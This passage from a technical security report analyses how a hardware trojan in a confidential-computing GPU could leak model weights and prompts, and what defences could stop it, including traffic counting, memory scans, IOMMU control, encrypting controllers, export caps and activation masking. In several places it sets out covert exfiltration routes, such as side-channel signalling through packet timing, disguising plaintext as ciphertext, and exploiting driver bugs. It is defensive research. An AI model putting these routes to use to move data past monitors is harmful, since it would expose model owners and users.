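| All scores for each token | 3.3 GB/s | 75 MB/s | 18 minutes |

The first row is optimistic, since headers and status messages take up a larger share of very small transfers. Even if a defender tolerated twice the expected traffic, the trojan would still need about 18 days to complete the theft. The defender has to set the actual margin by measuring the customer's own workload, but if a trojan is already active during those measurements, the baseline will include its traffic. It is therefore better to start from the data the software requests from the GPU, and then explain any difference between that and the measured traffic.

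The customer can control much of the data the GPU sends to the host through the design of the workload. Choosing tokens on the GPU reduces it the most. An application that needs token scores can often use only the twenty highest, and the software can pad its replies to a fixed size so that the expected total doesn't depend on what users ask. Traffic from offloading is harder to predict, but the CVM can log every transfer it requests.

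Counting the data the GPU sends protects weights much better than it protects small secrets. A trojan sending an extra 51 kB/s would need weeks to leak the weights, but it could leak every token the model generates in real time. A session key is only 32 bytes, so leaking one would expose the traffic it protects without noticeably increasing the volume of data sent.

### Measured speeds in confidential mode

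Published tests measure how fast legitimate data can move when the CVM and GPU have to encrypt it. Yang, Sonji and Jog tested an H100 at the University of Virginia for *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*. The Blackwell figures come from companies. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai tested a B200. Yin and Wang of Phala, a vendor of confidential computing software, tested a B300 and, for comparison, an H200 from the Hopper generation.

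| GPU | Test conditions | To the GPU | From the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 NVL | Intel TDX, processor fixed at 2.1 GHz, development mode | 3.03 GB/s | At most 3.03 GB/s |
| H200 | Intel TDX, one CUDA context | 10.03 GB/s | 10.35 GB/s |
| B200 | Intel TDX, one CUDA context, one thread | 10.2 GB/s | 10.7 GB/s |
| B300 | Intel TDX, one CUDA context | 11.26 GB/s | 12.08 GB/s |
| B300 | Intel TDX, best result with several processes | 34.18 GB/s | 39.98 GB/s |

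A CUDA context is the state that a program keeps on the GPU, including its memory and its queue of work. Adding threads within one context didn't speed up copying on the B200, and with sixteen threads the rate to the GPU fell to 5.4 GB/s. The B300 reached its higher rates by using separate processes, each with its own context.

These figures are rough. Yin and Wang ran each B300 test only once because their time on the machine was limited. Asad and Grunseid give 10.2 GB/s for copies to the GPU in one part of their paper and 3.5 GB/s in another, and do not explain the difference. The H100's low rate may be partly due to the fixed processor speed of the machine it was tested in, where one core could encrypt only 3.36 GB/s. If so, a similar server could not return all the scores in the earlier example, which would need about 3.3 GB/s.

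With confidential mode off, the B300 sent 57.38 GB/s to the host. With the mode on, a single context therefore left about 79% of that capacity idle. The limit comes from the encryption software and the channels that carry encrypted copies, not from the link. Yin and Wang confirmed that the software matters by disabling the processor's AES instructions on one of their machines, which cut the combined rate in both directions from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s.

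A trojan that skips encryption would avoid this bottleneck. Using only the unused bandwidth on the B300's link, it could send 80 gigabytes in under two seconds, probably without slowing legitimate copies much. Sustained traffic faster than the CVM can decrypt would be strong evidence of a problem, but a trojan would not need to send data that fast.

A drop in the model's speed is a poor warning sign because confidential mode also slows models, by widely varying amounts. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), another study led by Phala, measured a 6.85% loss for an eight-billion-parameter model on an H100 and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. Yin and Wang saw losses of 13% to 27% on the B300 during steady text generation. Asad and Grunseid put the loss at 1% to 3% on a well-configured B200 system and at 30% to 40% with standard software.

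Asad and Grunseid also found that single runs varied by about two percentage points. In one early test, they measured a 16% loss on a workload whose actual loss was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. Variation like this would hide a leak of 1 MB/s.

### Who can do the counting

The GPU's performance counters could measure its traffic, but NVIDIA disables them in full confidential mode because they could reveal what a customer's program is doing. Yang and colleagues ran their tests in a development mode that keeps the encryption and enables the counters. Their results are limited evidence of how a GPU behaves in full confidential mode, because the GPU can detect which mode it is in and a trojan could behave differently in each. In either mode, the GPU itself reports the counts, so a trojan could falsify them.

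The host can use counters in the main processor to measure the data the GPU sends. Perf Wiki's *Latest Manual Page of perf-iostat.1* describes a Linux tool that reports traffic at each PCIe root port, the point where a branch of PCIe devices joins the processor. The tool separates four kinds of traffic, and a defender needs two of them. "Inbound Write" covers data that a device writes to host memory. "Outbound Read" covers data that the processor reads from a device, which is how plaintext would leave if the trojan put it in the unprotected part of GPU memory.

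Several devices may share a root port, so the total may include data from devices other than the GPU. Some processors can narrow the count. The Linux kernel documentation's *NVIDIA Tegra410 SoC Uncore Performance Monitoring Unit (PMU)* describes counters that can monitor either chosen root ports or a single device. None of these counters would include data that passes directly between two devices below a PCIe switch.

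The larger problem is that the host's software reads the counters, so a hostile host can report any number. Host counts are still worth collecting if the operator is honest, because they could expose a trojan before anyone breaks into the server to collect the copied data.

Software in the CVM can keep a reliable record of the data it requested and decrypted. But it can read only its own memory, including the pages it shares with the host, so it cannot detect what the GPU writes to other host memory that the hypervisor has mapped. Asad and Grunseid's decryption log would not include data that nobody decrypts. The CVM can therefore supply the amount of data the GPU is expected to send, but something outside the CVM has to measure the total sent.

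An independent device on the PCIe link is the best source for that total. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that bus analysers are already common for debugging new chips and testing whether they meet the PCIe standard. Unlike an analyser, a device that only counts data wouldn't have to store up to 63 gigabytes of traffic a second. It could also work on a link protected by IDE, since encryption hides the contents of packets but not how much data crosses the link.

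| Counting point | What it can count | What it misses | Who could falsify the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Nothing in full confidential mode; some activity in development mode | Whatever the trojan hides | The trojan |
| Host | Traffic through the PCIe root port | NVLink, and transfers between devices below a switch | Anyone who controls the host |
| CVM | Data it requests and receives | Writes to memory outside the CVM | An attacker who has broken into the CVM |
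| Independent device | All traffic on the GPU's PCIe link, in both directions | NVLink and separate management connections | Anyone who controls the device or its reports |

Neither the GPU nor the host can easily falsify a comparison of the device's total with the CVM's record. The two counts have to cover the same period and treat packet overhead the same way. The device also has to send its counts to the customer in a form the host cannot alter, such as a signed report, and somebody has to prevent the operator from bypassing the device. A similar device could block or encrypt traffic instead of only counting it.

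On a server with several GPUs, counting NVLink traffic would help very little. Asad and Grunseid measured 156 GB/s in one common kind of exchange between four B200s with encrypted NVLink. A 2.3% margin on that traffic would hide 3.6 GB/s, enough to move 80 gigabytes in about 22 seconds. A trojaned GPU could leave plaintext in another GPU's unprotected memory, but the host would still have to read it over that second GPU's PCIe link, so the defender should count the PCIe traffic of every GPU in the group.

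The group may include GPUs other than the customer's own. Yin and Wang report that on the B300 server, host software sets the routes through the NVLink switches, and that a customer cannot verify those routes by attestation. A careful defender would count traffic from every GPU connected to the switches. A PCIe counter would still miss any plaintext that a GPU sent to host memory over NVLink.

### Checking whether shared memory looks encrypted

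A defender can also examine the contents of shared memory. AES-GCM ciphertext should look random, with each of the 256 possible byte values appearing about equally often. The byte values in trained weights are distributed much less evenly, because most weights are close to zero.

A model that stores its weights in bfloat16 uses 16 bits per weight, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The more significant byte of each weight contains the sign and most of the exponent. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 92% of them have a magnitude between 1/512 and 1/8, and that byte takes only six values across those weights.

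A 4,096-byte block holds 2,048 such weights. About 1,890 of them would have one of the six values in the more significant byte. In a block of ciphertext, the expected number is 48. A program could therefore distinguish weights from ciphertext using a single block, without knowing anything else about the model. The calculation assumes an idealised set of weights, and formats that pack each weight into four or eight bits may look more random.

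The test would also flag the queue headers and semaphores that an uncompromised H100 leaves unencrypted, as well as pages full of zeros. Asad and Grunseid found that the Linux kernel's general bounce buffer carried only disk and network traffic, while NVIDIA's driver kept separate buffers for the GPU. A checker that scanned all shared pages would therefore pick up disk and network data, some of which may be readable for ordinary reasons.

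A defender could reduce these false alarms by listing the known plaintext fields and flagging only larger blocks, but a trojan that wrote in small pieces might then escape notice.

A clean scan proves little, because the trojan could compress or scramble the data to look as random as ciphertext, or write it to pages outside the scan. The CVM can examine only the pages it shares, and scanning the rest requires the host's cooperation. Even an honest host would need about 96 seconds to read 960 gigabytes of memory at 10 GB/s, and a collector could remove the data before the scan reached it.

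A model owner can run a more specific test by searching shared pages for exact sequences from its own weights. The search should run inside the CVM, because giving the host the sequences would disclose part of the model. A long match would be very unlikely to occur by chance, but faulty software in the CVM could cause one by failing to encrypt a transfer. The owner would have to rule that out before blaming the GPU.

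## Placing controls outside the GPU

Counting traffic and scanning memory can reveal a leak only after it has started. A component outside the GPU could prevent the leak, because a trojan in the GPU cannot switch off a check that runs on another chip. It might block the GPU from accessing memory the collector can read, encrypt whatever the GPU sends, or limit how much data the host can send out of the building. Each option requires the customer to trust another component. Most of the evidence comes from research prototypes and one draft standard, so an assessor should expect custom installations rather than finished products.

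### Taking the IOMMU away from the host

The IOMMU can already block a GPU's writes, but on an ordinary server the host's hypervisor fills in the IOMMU's tables, and in this attack the host is hostile. A small, separate hypervisor could take over those tables. It would start before the operator's software, run beneath it, and control both the IOMMU and the processor's page tables, which determine what memory each program can read. The operator's hypervisor would run as a guest and could not change either.

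The small hypervisor would enforce one rule. Let *G* be the set of memory pages the GPU can write, and *H* the set of pages that the host's software, or any device it controls, can read. The two sets must have nothing in common:

*G* ∩ *H* = ∅

In an ordinary confidential setup, the GPU can write to the bounce buffer and the host can read it. The earlier example had a server with 1,024 gigabytes of memory and a 64-gigabyte CVM. If its GPU needed a 4-gigabyte buffer, the small hypervisor would open that buffer only to the GPU and the CVM. The host would keep the other 956 gigabytes, and the GPU could not write to any of them. A trojan could still fill the buffer with plaintext, but the collector could not read it, so this defence removes the third of the attack's four conditions. The IOMMU would also report refused writes to the small hypervisor instead of the compromised host, which would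 make them useful evidence.

The rule covers only system memory, so the hypervisor has to close the other exits as well:

- It must close the GPU's address windows to the host, which could otherwise read plaintext from registers or from the unprotected part of GPU memory.
- It must make the PCIe switches send traffic between devices up to the IOMMU, and refuse any transfer between the GPU and the host's network card.
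- It must apply the same restrictions to every GPU on the same NVLink network.

The motherboard's management controller needs separate treatment, because it has its own processor, which the page tables don't govern.

A customer would verify the small hypervisor through the processor's attestation before sending any data. Attestation doesn't show that the code is correct, so an independent reviewer has to check it, and the hypervisor should be small so that it is easier to review. The customer also has to trust the processor and its attestation keys, which attacks such as TEE.fail can expose.

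*ACAI* (2023) describes a prototype that implements part of this idea. Arm's design for confidential computing includes a trusted hypervisor and trusted firmware alongside the ordinary, untrusted hypervisor. The researchers modified all three so that CVMs could use a GPU and an FPGA without any change to those devices. Compared with native execution, the average overhead was 49× in a mode that encrypts the data and 0.7× in a mode that relies on access control. Programs that didn't use the protection slowed by at most 4.2%. These figures are a rough guide to real chips because the prototype used Arm's public simulator, but they suggest that access control adds far less overhead than encryption in software. The researchers aimed to give CVMs secure access to accelerators, so their results are weaker evidence that the same software could contain a hostile accelerator.

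For a cloud operator, the main drawback may be loss of control. The operator would no longer run the lowest layer of software on its own server, and each update to that layer would change the measurement that customers check.

### When the GPU attacks its driver

Even if a control limits which pages a GPU can write, the contents of those pages can still be dangerous. The GPU has to exchange messages with its driver, and a hostile GPU can send messages that exploit mistakes in the driver's code.

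*GPUBreach* (2026) demonstrates this with a GPU that attackers took over through software. The attack begins with Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in one part of a memory chip by repeatedly accessing another part. This gives an ordinary program control of the GPU's memory. The IOMMU was on, so the GPU could reach only the system memory that its driver had set aside for it. The attack still succeeded because the driver trusted the messages it found there. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto, one of the researchers, as saying that memory-safety bugs in NVIDIA's driver then gave the attackers full control of the host. Such bugs let a program write outside the memory meant for it.

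According to daily.dev, the researchers used an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that is older than the H100 and has no confidential mode. The Rowhammer step may not work on a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory, but a trojan wouldn't need that step because it would already be inside the GPU.

In a confidential deployment, the driver runs in the CVM and checks that messages come from the GPU. This stops the host from forging a message, but a trojaned GPU may have access to the session keys and could encrypt a harmful message correctly. If the driver had an exploitable bug, the trojan might gain control of the CVM. It could then make the CVM copy plaintext from private memory into the pages used for network traffic, which the host can read. The collector would have its shared memory again, even though the small hypervisor still enforced its rule on the GPU.

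GPUBreach did not test this version of the attack, but the risk is serious enough to affect the design. The driver should treat every message from the GPU as potentially hostile. Operators could also run the driver in its own CVM, which would have no network access and would pass only fixed-format results to a second CVM that communicates with users. The extra copying would slow the system somewhat, and the code that checks the format would need as careful a review as the hypervisor.

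### Encrypting whatever leaves the GPU

A controller sits between the GPU and the rest of the server, so every PCIe packet has to pass through it. The controller encrypts the GPU's output with a key that the GPU does not have. The attack requires a write path that skips encryption, and the controller leaves no such path to the host over PCIe.

The idea goes back to HETEE, a design from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and several universities. Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment*. They set out to protect computation on ordinary accelerators without changing any chips. Their controller is a separate computer with its own processor and memory, attached to the server through programmable PCIe switches. The customer sends it encrypted code and data. The controller decrypts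 them, runs the GPU's driver itself, and encrypts the results before they reach the host's memory.

While the GPU does protected work, the switches attach it to the controller's address space and hide it from the host. If the switches enforce this separation, a trojan's writes should end up in the controller's memory. Plaintext still travels between the controller and the GPU, so the designers put both in a tamper-resistant box.

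To make better use of expensive accelerators, HETEE's controller can return a GPU to the host between protected jobs, after a reset that is supposed to clear it. A customer worried about trojans should refuse this feature. On an NVIDIA TITAN X, a software reset took about a second but might not have cleared every part of the chip. Cutting the power cleared everything but took minutes. A trojan could keep data through the software reset and release it once the host had the GPU back. The operator should therefore use the GPU only for protected work, even though this gives up the efficiency of sharing it.

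*Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2020) extended the design to a whole rack. The new design moves the drivers and AI software from the controller to small servers that the controller checks and isolates, which leaves less code in the controller to trust.

HETEE requires programmers to change their applications and requires data centres to install special switches. *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) avoids both requirements by placing a smaller controller between one accelerator and the PCIe bus. A companion program in the CVM encrypts outgoing data and decrypts results, so the GPU's driver and applications run unmodified.

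With a controller of this kind, a trojan's write would go as follows:

1. The trojan sends a packet containing part of a plaintext tensor towards system memory.
2. The controller receives the packet before the host can read it, and compares its type, sender and address with a list of rules.
3. If the address belongs to the CVM's buffer for results, the controller encrypts the contents with a key it shares with the CVM. If no rule allows the packet, the controller drops it.
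4. The collector copies the buffer and exports it, but it has only ciphertext.

This sequence is an inference from the design. Wang and colleagues trust the accelerator's vendor and assume its firmware contains nothing malicious. They designed their controller to stop attackers outside the accelerator, so their rules let some packets through in readable form.

| Type of packet | What ccAI's controller does | What the host would get if a trojan put plaintext there |
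|---|---|---|
| From an unauthorised sender, or not covered by any rule | Blocks it | Nothing |
| Weights, prompts and results | Encrypts the contents and checks for tampering | Ciphertext |
| Control values and generic model code | Checks for tampering only | Plaintext |
| Interrupts and routine status information | Passes it on unchanged | Plaintext |

The last two rows list paths that carry little data, but they could still leak a key. Suppose the GPU returns 1,000 unencrypted four-byte status values a second. A trojan that controlled all of them could send 4 kB/s, so it would need about 231 days to leak 80 gigabytes but only 8 milliseconds to leak a 32-byte key.

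A controller meant to withstand a malicious GPU should also encrypt status values and generate interrupts itself instead of forwarding the GPU's. The host can also see the size, address and timing of each packet, and a trojan could vary these to signal data. The controller can prevent this by sending fixed-size blocks to fixed addresses on a fixed schedule. Padding uses bandwidth and waiting for the schedule delays results, so this controller would be slower than the published prototypes.

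### What the prototypes cost

| Prototype | Set-up | Reported loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| HETEE, 2019 | FPGA controller, NVIDIA GPUs, several neural networks | On average 12.34% of throughput for inference and 9.87% for training |
| HETEE, 2020 | Rack-scale design, ResNet152 image model | At most 2.17% for inference and 0.95% for training |
| ccAI, 2025 | FPGA controller, five accelerators from three makers, language models | 0.05% to 5.67% |

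The slowdown from an external controller is small enough for many customers to accept. In ccAI's tests with a seven-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA A100, the controller increased response time by less than 1% when the GPU handled one request at a time, and by about 5% when it handled 24 or more at once. One chart shows 6.13% extra delay before the first word of an answer, slightly above the range in the paper's summary. When the researchers limited GPU memory so that the cache spilled into the CVM's memory, the controller added less than two percentage points to the slowdown caused by the spilling.

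Performance depends heavily on how the CVM and the controller communicate. In an early version, they exchanged a separate message for each small piece of work. Batching those messages and using faster encryption cut the response time by almost 90%, so an implementation without these optimizations could be far slower than the published one.

Wang and colleagues also tested a link half as fast as the H100's. A controller for an H100 would have to encrypt up to 63 gigabytes a second in each direction. Dedicated hardware could do this, but the prototype doesn't demonstrate it. None of the three NVIDIA GPUs in the tests has a confidential mode, and NVIDIA's driver may not work smoothly with a second layer of encryption around its own. With IDE, the controller also cannot read packets that the GPU has encrypted for the processor's port, so the encrypted link would have to end at the controller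 and a new one would have to start on the other side.

With a confidential GPU, an external controller does not need to handle the customer's plaintext. The controllers in HETEE and ccAI do handle it, because they decrypt incoming data for accelerators that cannot do so themselves, and a trojan in such a controller would be as dangerous as one in the GPU. An H100 can decrypt its own input, so the controller could pass that input through as ciphertext and add its own encryption to everything the GPU sends back. The controller would then see weights or prompts only if the GPU misbehaved, and an attacker would have to corrupt both chips to get them out.

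This works best if the two chips have different designers and come from different factories. The controller is also far simpler than a GPU, so it is a better candidate for proofs and imaging, which are very hard to apply to a GPU. If a foundry made the controller with features of 40 nanometres or larger, a laboratory could find most kinds of alteration by imaging, although the link might be slower.

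### NVLink and network ports

A PCIe controller can't prevent a leak if the GPU can send data around it, for example over NVLink to a second GPU that has no controller. An accelerator with its own network port can also bypass the controller, since it may send data without involving the host.

According to Wang and colleagues, extending ccAI beyond PCIe would require a connection that carries data in units like packets, each with a header the controller can read, and uses a public format. NVIDIA controls NVLink, so an independent company would probably need NVIDIA's help to build an NVLink controller. The controller would also have to be very fast, since the exchange between four B200s described earlier reached 156 GB/s.

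Treating the whole NVLink group as one untrusted device may be easier. The operator would seal the GPUs and their switches in one enclosure and put a controller on every connection that leaves it. Traffic inside the enclosure could stay as it is, because no host software could read it. An eight-GPU server would need eight PCIe controllers, plus controls on the management connections. If the GPU connects to the processor over NVLink-C2C, as in Vera Rubin, there is no PCIe link between them on which to put a controller, so the customer would have to rely on access controls in NVIDIA's own processor.

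### Limiting what the host can send out

A cap on outbound data targets the fourth condition, the host's ability to send the data out, so it works even if the trojan has given the collector a complete copy of the model. The cap has to be in hardware that the host cannot reconfigure and cover every connection out of the protected area, including the management network.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and takes up one terabyte. Over an unrestricted network connection of ten gigabits a second, the collector could export it in about 13 minutes. Now suppose the operator caps outbound data at 5 gigabytes a day for one of the text-generating GPUs from the earlier example, which returns about 4.4 gigabytes of tokens a day. If the collector uses only the spare 0.6 gigabytes, the theft takes almost five years. If the collector uses the whole 5 gigabytes, the theft takes 200 days, but users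 stop receiving answers.

The same margin protects much less when the operator serves more users:

| GPUs generating text | Daily cap | Time to export 1 TB with spare capacity only | Time to export 1 TB with the whole cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 GB | 4.8 years | 200 days |
| 10 | 50 GB | 174 days | 20 days |
| 200 | 1,000 GB | 9 days | 1 day |

With 200 GPUs, legitimate answers total almost the size of the model every day, so a cap that lets them through cannot stop a thief for long. Caps therefore suit a company's internal research better than a popular public service. The calculation should also use the smallest copy worth stealing, since a thief might accept a compressed model half the size that works slightly worse.

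Like counting traffic, a cap does little to protect keys or users' privacy. Five gigabytes a day is enough to carry everything that many thousands of people type. The cap also can't be used to distinguish a normal answer from one in which a trojan has hidden data.

The cap is inconvenient for the operator. With a limit of 5 gigabytes per day, a one-terabyte checkpoint would take 200 days to cross the boundary, so staff would have to carry backups out on encrypted drives. The customer would then have to trust those staff and drives, as well as the device that enforces the cap and anyone who can change its setting.

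### The SL5 standard

The most detailed public proposal for such a cap is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They belong to a non-profit task force that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. The task force takes the term SL5 from RAND's 2024 report and uses it for a system that could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. The draft describes an attacker who has the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to a billion dollars, and who could realistically try to tamper with a chip.

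The draft proposes keeping model weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Each enclave stays within one building and runs only approved, signed software. Hardware at its edge limits the rate of outbound data so that stealing the weights would be impractically slow, even if every other defence failed and nobody noticed the attempt. The draft gives no figure for the limit, but recommends that each organisation set one according to the size of its model and the threats it faces.

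They acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. To save capacity, they suggest removing the reasoning a model writes before its answer, or combining results inside the enclave. They also warn that training one model across several sites might become infeasible. One speculative workaround is for staff to carry each day's training updates between sites on physical media.

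The draft's guidance on tampering warns that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can "install hardware backdoors that bypass all other security mechanisms". This is true of the protections inside the accelerator, but not of the draft's own export limit, because a trojan in a GPU cannot control a rate limiter at the edge of the enclave. Whoever is collecting the data would have to defeat the limiter separately or find someone to carry the data out.

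Other parts of the standard depend on the accelerator behaving correctly. Under the draft, organisations should test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that memory isolation, attestation and firmware checks work as specified, but an altered GPU could pass those tests. For long-distance links between buildings, the draft requires two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the data. A controller outside a confidential GPU would apply the same principle to the link between the GPU and the host, although the draft doesn't require such a controller.

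### Isolation controlled by the accelerator

The draft would also give accelerators more responsibility. It criticises NVIDIA's Blackwell because its memory isolation and code checks depend on protections in the main processor. It describes Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, as a promising alternative. In Ascend-CC, the accelerator isolates its own memory, so the customer doesn't have to trust the main processor. The accelerator's firmware also checks that operations run in an approved order, which is meant to stop a hostile host from combining permitted operations into one that leaks data.

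The case for this design is strong if the accelerator can be trusted. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections in main processors, and a CVM contains a whole operating system that could have flaws. Taking the processor out of the trust boundary would make attacks like TEE.fail much less useful against the model. It would also expose less customer data to a compromised GPU, since no CVM would have to share its private memory with the device.

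Ascend-CC removes none of the four conditions when the accelerator contains a trojan. The accelerator still computes on plaintext, and the chip that might contain the trojan controls what the host can read. Checking the order of operations doesn't help, because a trojan in the circuits can act without being part of any operation. A customer who adopted such a design might also stop using trusted software on the processor and so lose the chance to put the IOMMU under safer control. An external controller or an export cap could still provide an independent check, so Thiergart and colleagues are right to combine accelerator-controlled isolation with a limit enforced elsewhere.

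### The proposed secure weight module

Some experts want hardware built specifically to protect model weights. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) collected the views of more than twenty people from industry, government and research organisations. They ranked wider use of confidential computing fourth among the most important priorities and a tamper-proof secure weight module eighth. They describe the module as specialised hardware that protects model weights against theft or misuse.

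How much a module would help against a trojan depends on whether the module only stores the weights or also does the calculations. If it releases the weights to an ordinary external GPU, it protects the stored copy, but a trojan in that GPU can still read the weights once they arrive. If the module does the calculations itself, it becomes another accelerator, and the customer has to ask the same questions about its circuits.

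The most useful design would enclose the GPU and control everything that leaves the enclosure. HETEE's tamper-resistant box already roughly follows this design, and a weight module could add a hardware limit on output. A buyer of such a product should ask who makes the chip at its boundary, whether that chip encrypts every outgoing connection, and whether it would still do so if the GPU inside were malicious.

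## Keeping plaintext from the GPU

An external controller or an export cap limits what can happen to plaintext after a trojan reads it, but doesn't prevent the reading. Some methods instead remove the first of the attack's four conditions by giving the GPU only numbers that mean nothing without a secret held elsewhere. The GPU still does most of the multiplication. A trojan could copy everything in the CPR, and the collector could export it, but the copy would not reveal the protected data. An unmodified model needs plaintext to run, so each method changes how the model runs. Most hide the prompts or the weights, but not both.

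### Masking the activations

Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, split a neural network between a trusted processor and an untrusted GPU. Before the processor sends activations *x* to the GPU, it adds a random mask *r*. The GPU multiplies the masked activations by the weight matrix *W*, and the processor subtracts the mask's effect:

(*x* + *r*)*W* − *rW* = *xW*

The processor computes *rW* beforehand. When a request arrives, it only has to add and subtract.

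A small example uses arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11. Let *x* = (3, 5), and let *W* have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3).

1. The processor picks *r* = (4, 6) and computes *rW* = (8, 22), which is (8, 0) modulo 11.
2. It sends the GPU *x* + *r* = (7, 11), which is (7, 0).
3. The GPU multiplies (7, 0) by *W* and returns (14, 7), which is (3, 7).
4. The processor subtracts (8, 0) and gets (−5, 7), which is (6, 7).

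Multiplying *x* by *W* directly gives (6, 18), which is also (6, 7).

If the processor picks *r* at random, (7, 0) reveals nothing about *x* to the GPU, because each of the 121 possible values of *x* fits (7, 0) with exactly one mask. The sums must wrap around at 11 because in ordinary arithmetic, with activations and masks between 0 and 10, a sum of 20 would reveal that both were 10. Modular arithmetic works on whole numbers, so the processor has to round the weights and activations first. Tramèr and Boneh lost less than 0.5% in accuracy from this rounding.

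The GPU needs *W* itself for step 3, so masking protects activations but not weights, and a trojan could still export the whole model. This is acceptable for a customer running an open-weight model, because only the prompts are secret, but not for a company protecting its own model.

Slalom also checks the GPU's answers with Freivalds' algorithm. The processor picks a secret vector *s* and computes *Ws* in advance. With *s* = (2, 7), *Ws* is (0, 10). The processor then compares *x* · *Ws* with the result times *s*, and both come to 6. If the GPU had returned a value that unmasked to (6, 8), the second number would have been 2. With larger numbers and repeated checks, the chance that a wrong answer from the GPU would go undetected in a 50-layer network was less than 1 in 22 billion. The check would catch a trojan that corrupts results but not one that only copies data.

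### Why each mask works only once

Suppose the processor reuses *r* = (4, 6) for new activations (4, 5). The GPU receives (8, 0), and subtracting the earlier (7, 0) gives (1, 0), the difference between the two sets of activations. An attacker who knows one set, perhaps because they submitted that prompt, can work out the mask and then the other set.

Each product therefore needs a new mask and a new *rW*, which takes as many multiplications as *xW*. The GPU can't compute *rW*, because it would then have the mask. Slalom moves the processor's work to quiet periods without reducing it, but a busy AI service may not have any. Tramèr and Boneh recommend Slalom for data that arrives at irregular intervals.

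Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, show that activations are not fully hidden if the processor stores a few masks with their corrections and mixes them in random proportions, as designers have been tempted to do. Suppose every mask is a random multiple of (4, 6). Adding the mask doesn't change the result of six times the first number minus four times the second. From (7, 0), the GPU can calculate 42, which is 9 modulo 11. The real activations, (3, 5), give 18 − 20 = −2, which is also 9, so the calculation reveals an exact fact about *x*. If a layer had 4,096 activations and the processor mixed ten stored masks, the GPU could calculate at least 4,086 such facts. The attacker first has to work out which combinations the masks leave unchanged, which Saini and colleagues do by observing many requests.

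*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a safer shortcut. The system publishes a large set of mask ingredients, along with the product of each ingredient and the weights. For each request, the trusted side secretly combines a few ingredients into a mask and combines the matching products into its correction. The ingredients are varied enough that the masks aren't confined to a few directions. Secrecy depends on dual-LPN, a standard cryptographic assumption that such sparse combinations look random. The paper also reports that an earlier scheme for deriving fresh masks from reusable material could leak information about the input, which is a reason for buyers to ask for a security proof as well as a speed test.

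### What masking costs for a transformer

The processor can remove a mask by subtraction after the GPU multiplies masked data by fixed weights, but not after the GPU applies the nonlinear functions between layers. One common function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it should turn −3 into 0. If the processor adds a mask of 4 to −3, the GPU applies the function to 1 and returns 1. Subtracting the function's output for the mask, which is 4, then gives −3 instead of 0. The processor therefore has to unmask the result of each multiplication, apply the function itself and mask the output again.

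In the image model VGG16, nonlinear functions took only about 1.5% of the computation on one processor thread. Transformers, the design behind most language models, are harder to handle because their attention step multiplies activations by other activations. Neither factor is known in advance, so the processor can't prepare a correction. Maverick computes attention on the trusted side.

The work that masking leaves to the processor grows with the length of the text. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-billion-parameter Llama model with 3,072 activations per token, widening to about 8,192 in the feed-forward part of each layer. With 8,000 earlier tokens, attention takes about 49 million multiplications per layer for each new token, while the three feed-forward matrices, which the GPU can handle, take about 75 million. Masking therefore takes a smaller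 share of the work off the processor as conversations get longer.

Each layer also needs about four round trips between the processor and the GPU: one for the three products that feed attention, one for attention's output, and two for the feed-forward part. A 32-layer model therefore needs about 129 round trips per token, including one for the final scores. At 50 tokens a second, each trip can average at most 155 microseconds, including the GPU's work. Over a network with a 10-millisecond round trip, network delay alone would take about 1.3 seconds per token.

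The traffic is heavy too. Two of the feed-forward products return 8,192 numbers each, together about 66 kB per layer at four bytes a number. A 30-layer model would return about 2 MB per token from those products alone. In the earlier example of 256 sequences at 50 steps a second, the GPU would then send the processor 25 GB/s instead of 51 kB/s. The higher figure is about twice the rate a single CUDA context reached on the B300. Counting bytes would hardly reveal a trojan leaking the weights amid that much legitimate traffic.

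Batan Arachchige and colleagues adapted Slalom to Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, with Intel TDX as the trusted side. They compared it with their own scheme, which avoids rounding by adding a limited amount of random noise in ordinary arithmetic. Their scheme was at most 43% faster than Slalom and almost twice as fast as running the whole model on the processor. A twofold speedup over the processor is a modest gain for an operator who has paid for a GPU. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests on image models, an unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the processor alone, while Slalom with both privacy and integrity protection was 4 to 11 times as fast.

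SpliTEE's noise gives a weaker guarantee than a full mask because it must be kept small enough to avoid rounding errors. In tests, even an attacker who trained on noisy data produced reconstructions that matched the real prompt little better than an unrelated prompt would. Without masking, the attacker reconstructed prompts with almost 80% accuracy. Any scheme that hides weights but sends activations in the clear therefore exposes users' prompts.

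Maverick runs a much larger model by using a trusted GPU in place of the processor. On Qwen2.5-72B, with H200 GPUs connected by NVLink, the trusted side took 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, not counting the time to prepare masks. Rounding changed a standard measure of text prediction by at most 0.04% for the Qwen models. But the trusted GPU handles plaintext activations, so masking the data sent to the other GPU achieves nothing if both come from the same compromised design. A customer worried about trojans would want a trusted side with an independent design, and most of the published speed depends on that side being a GPU.

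### Why weights are harder to mask

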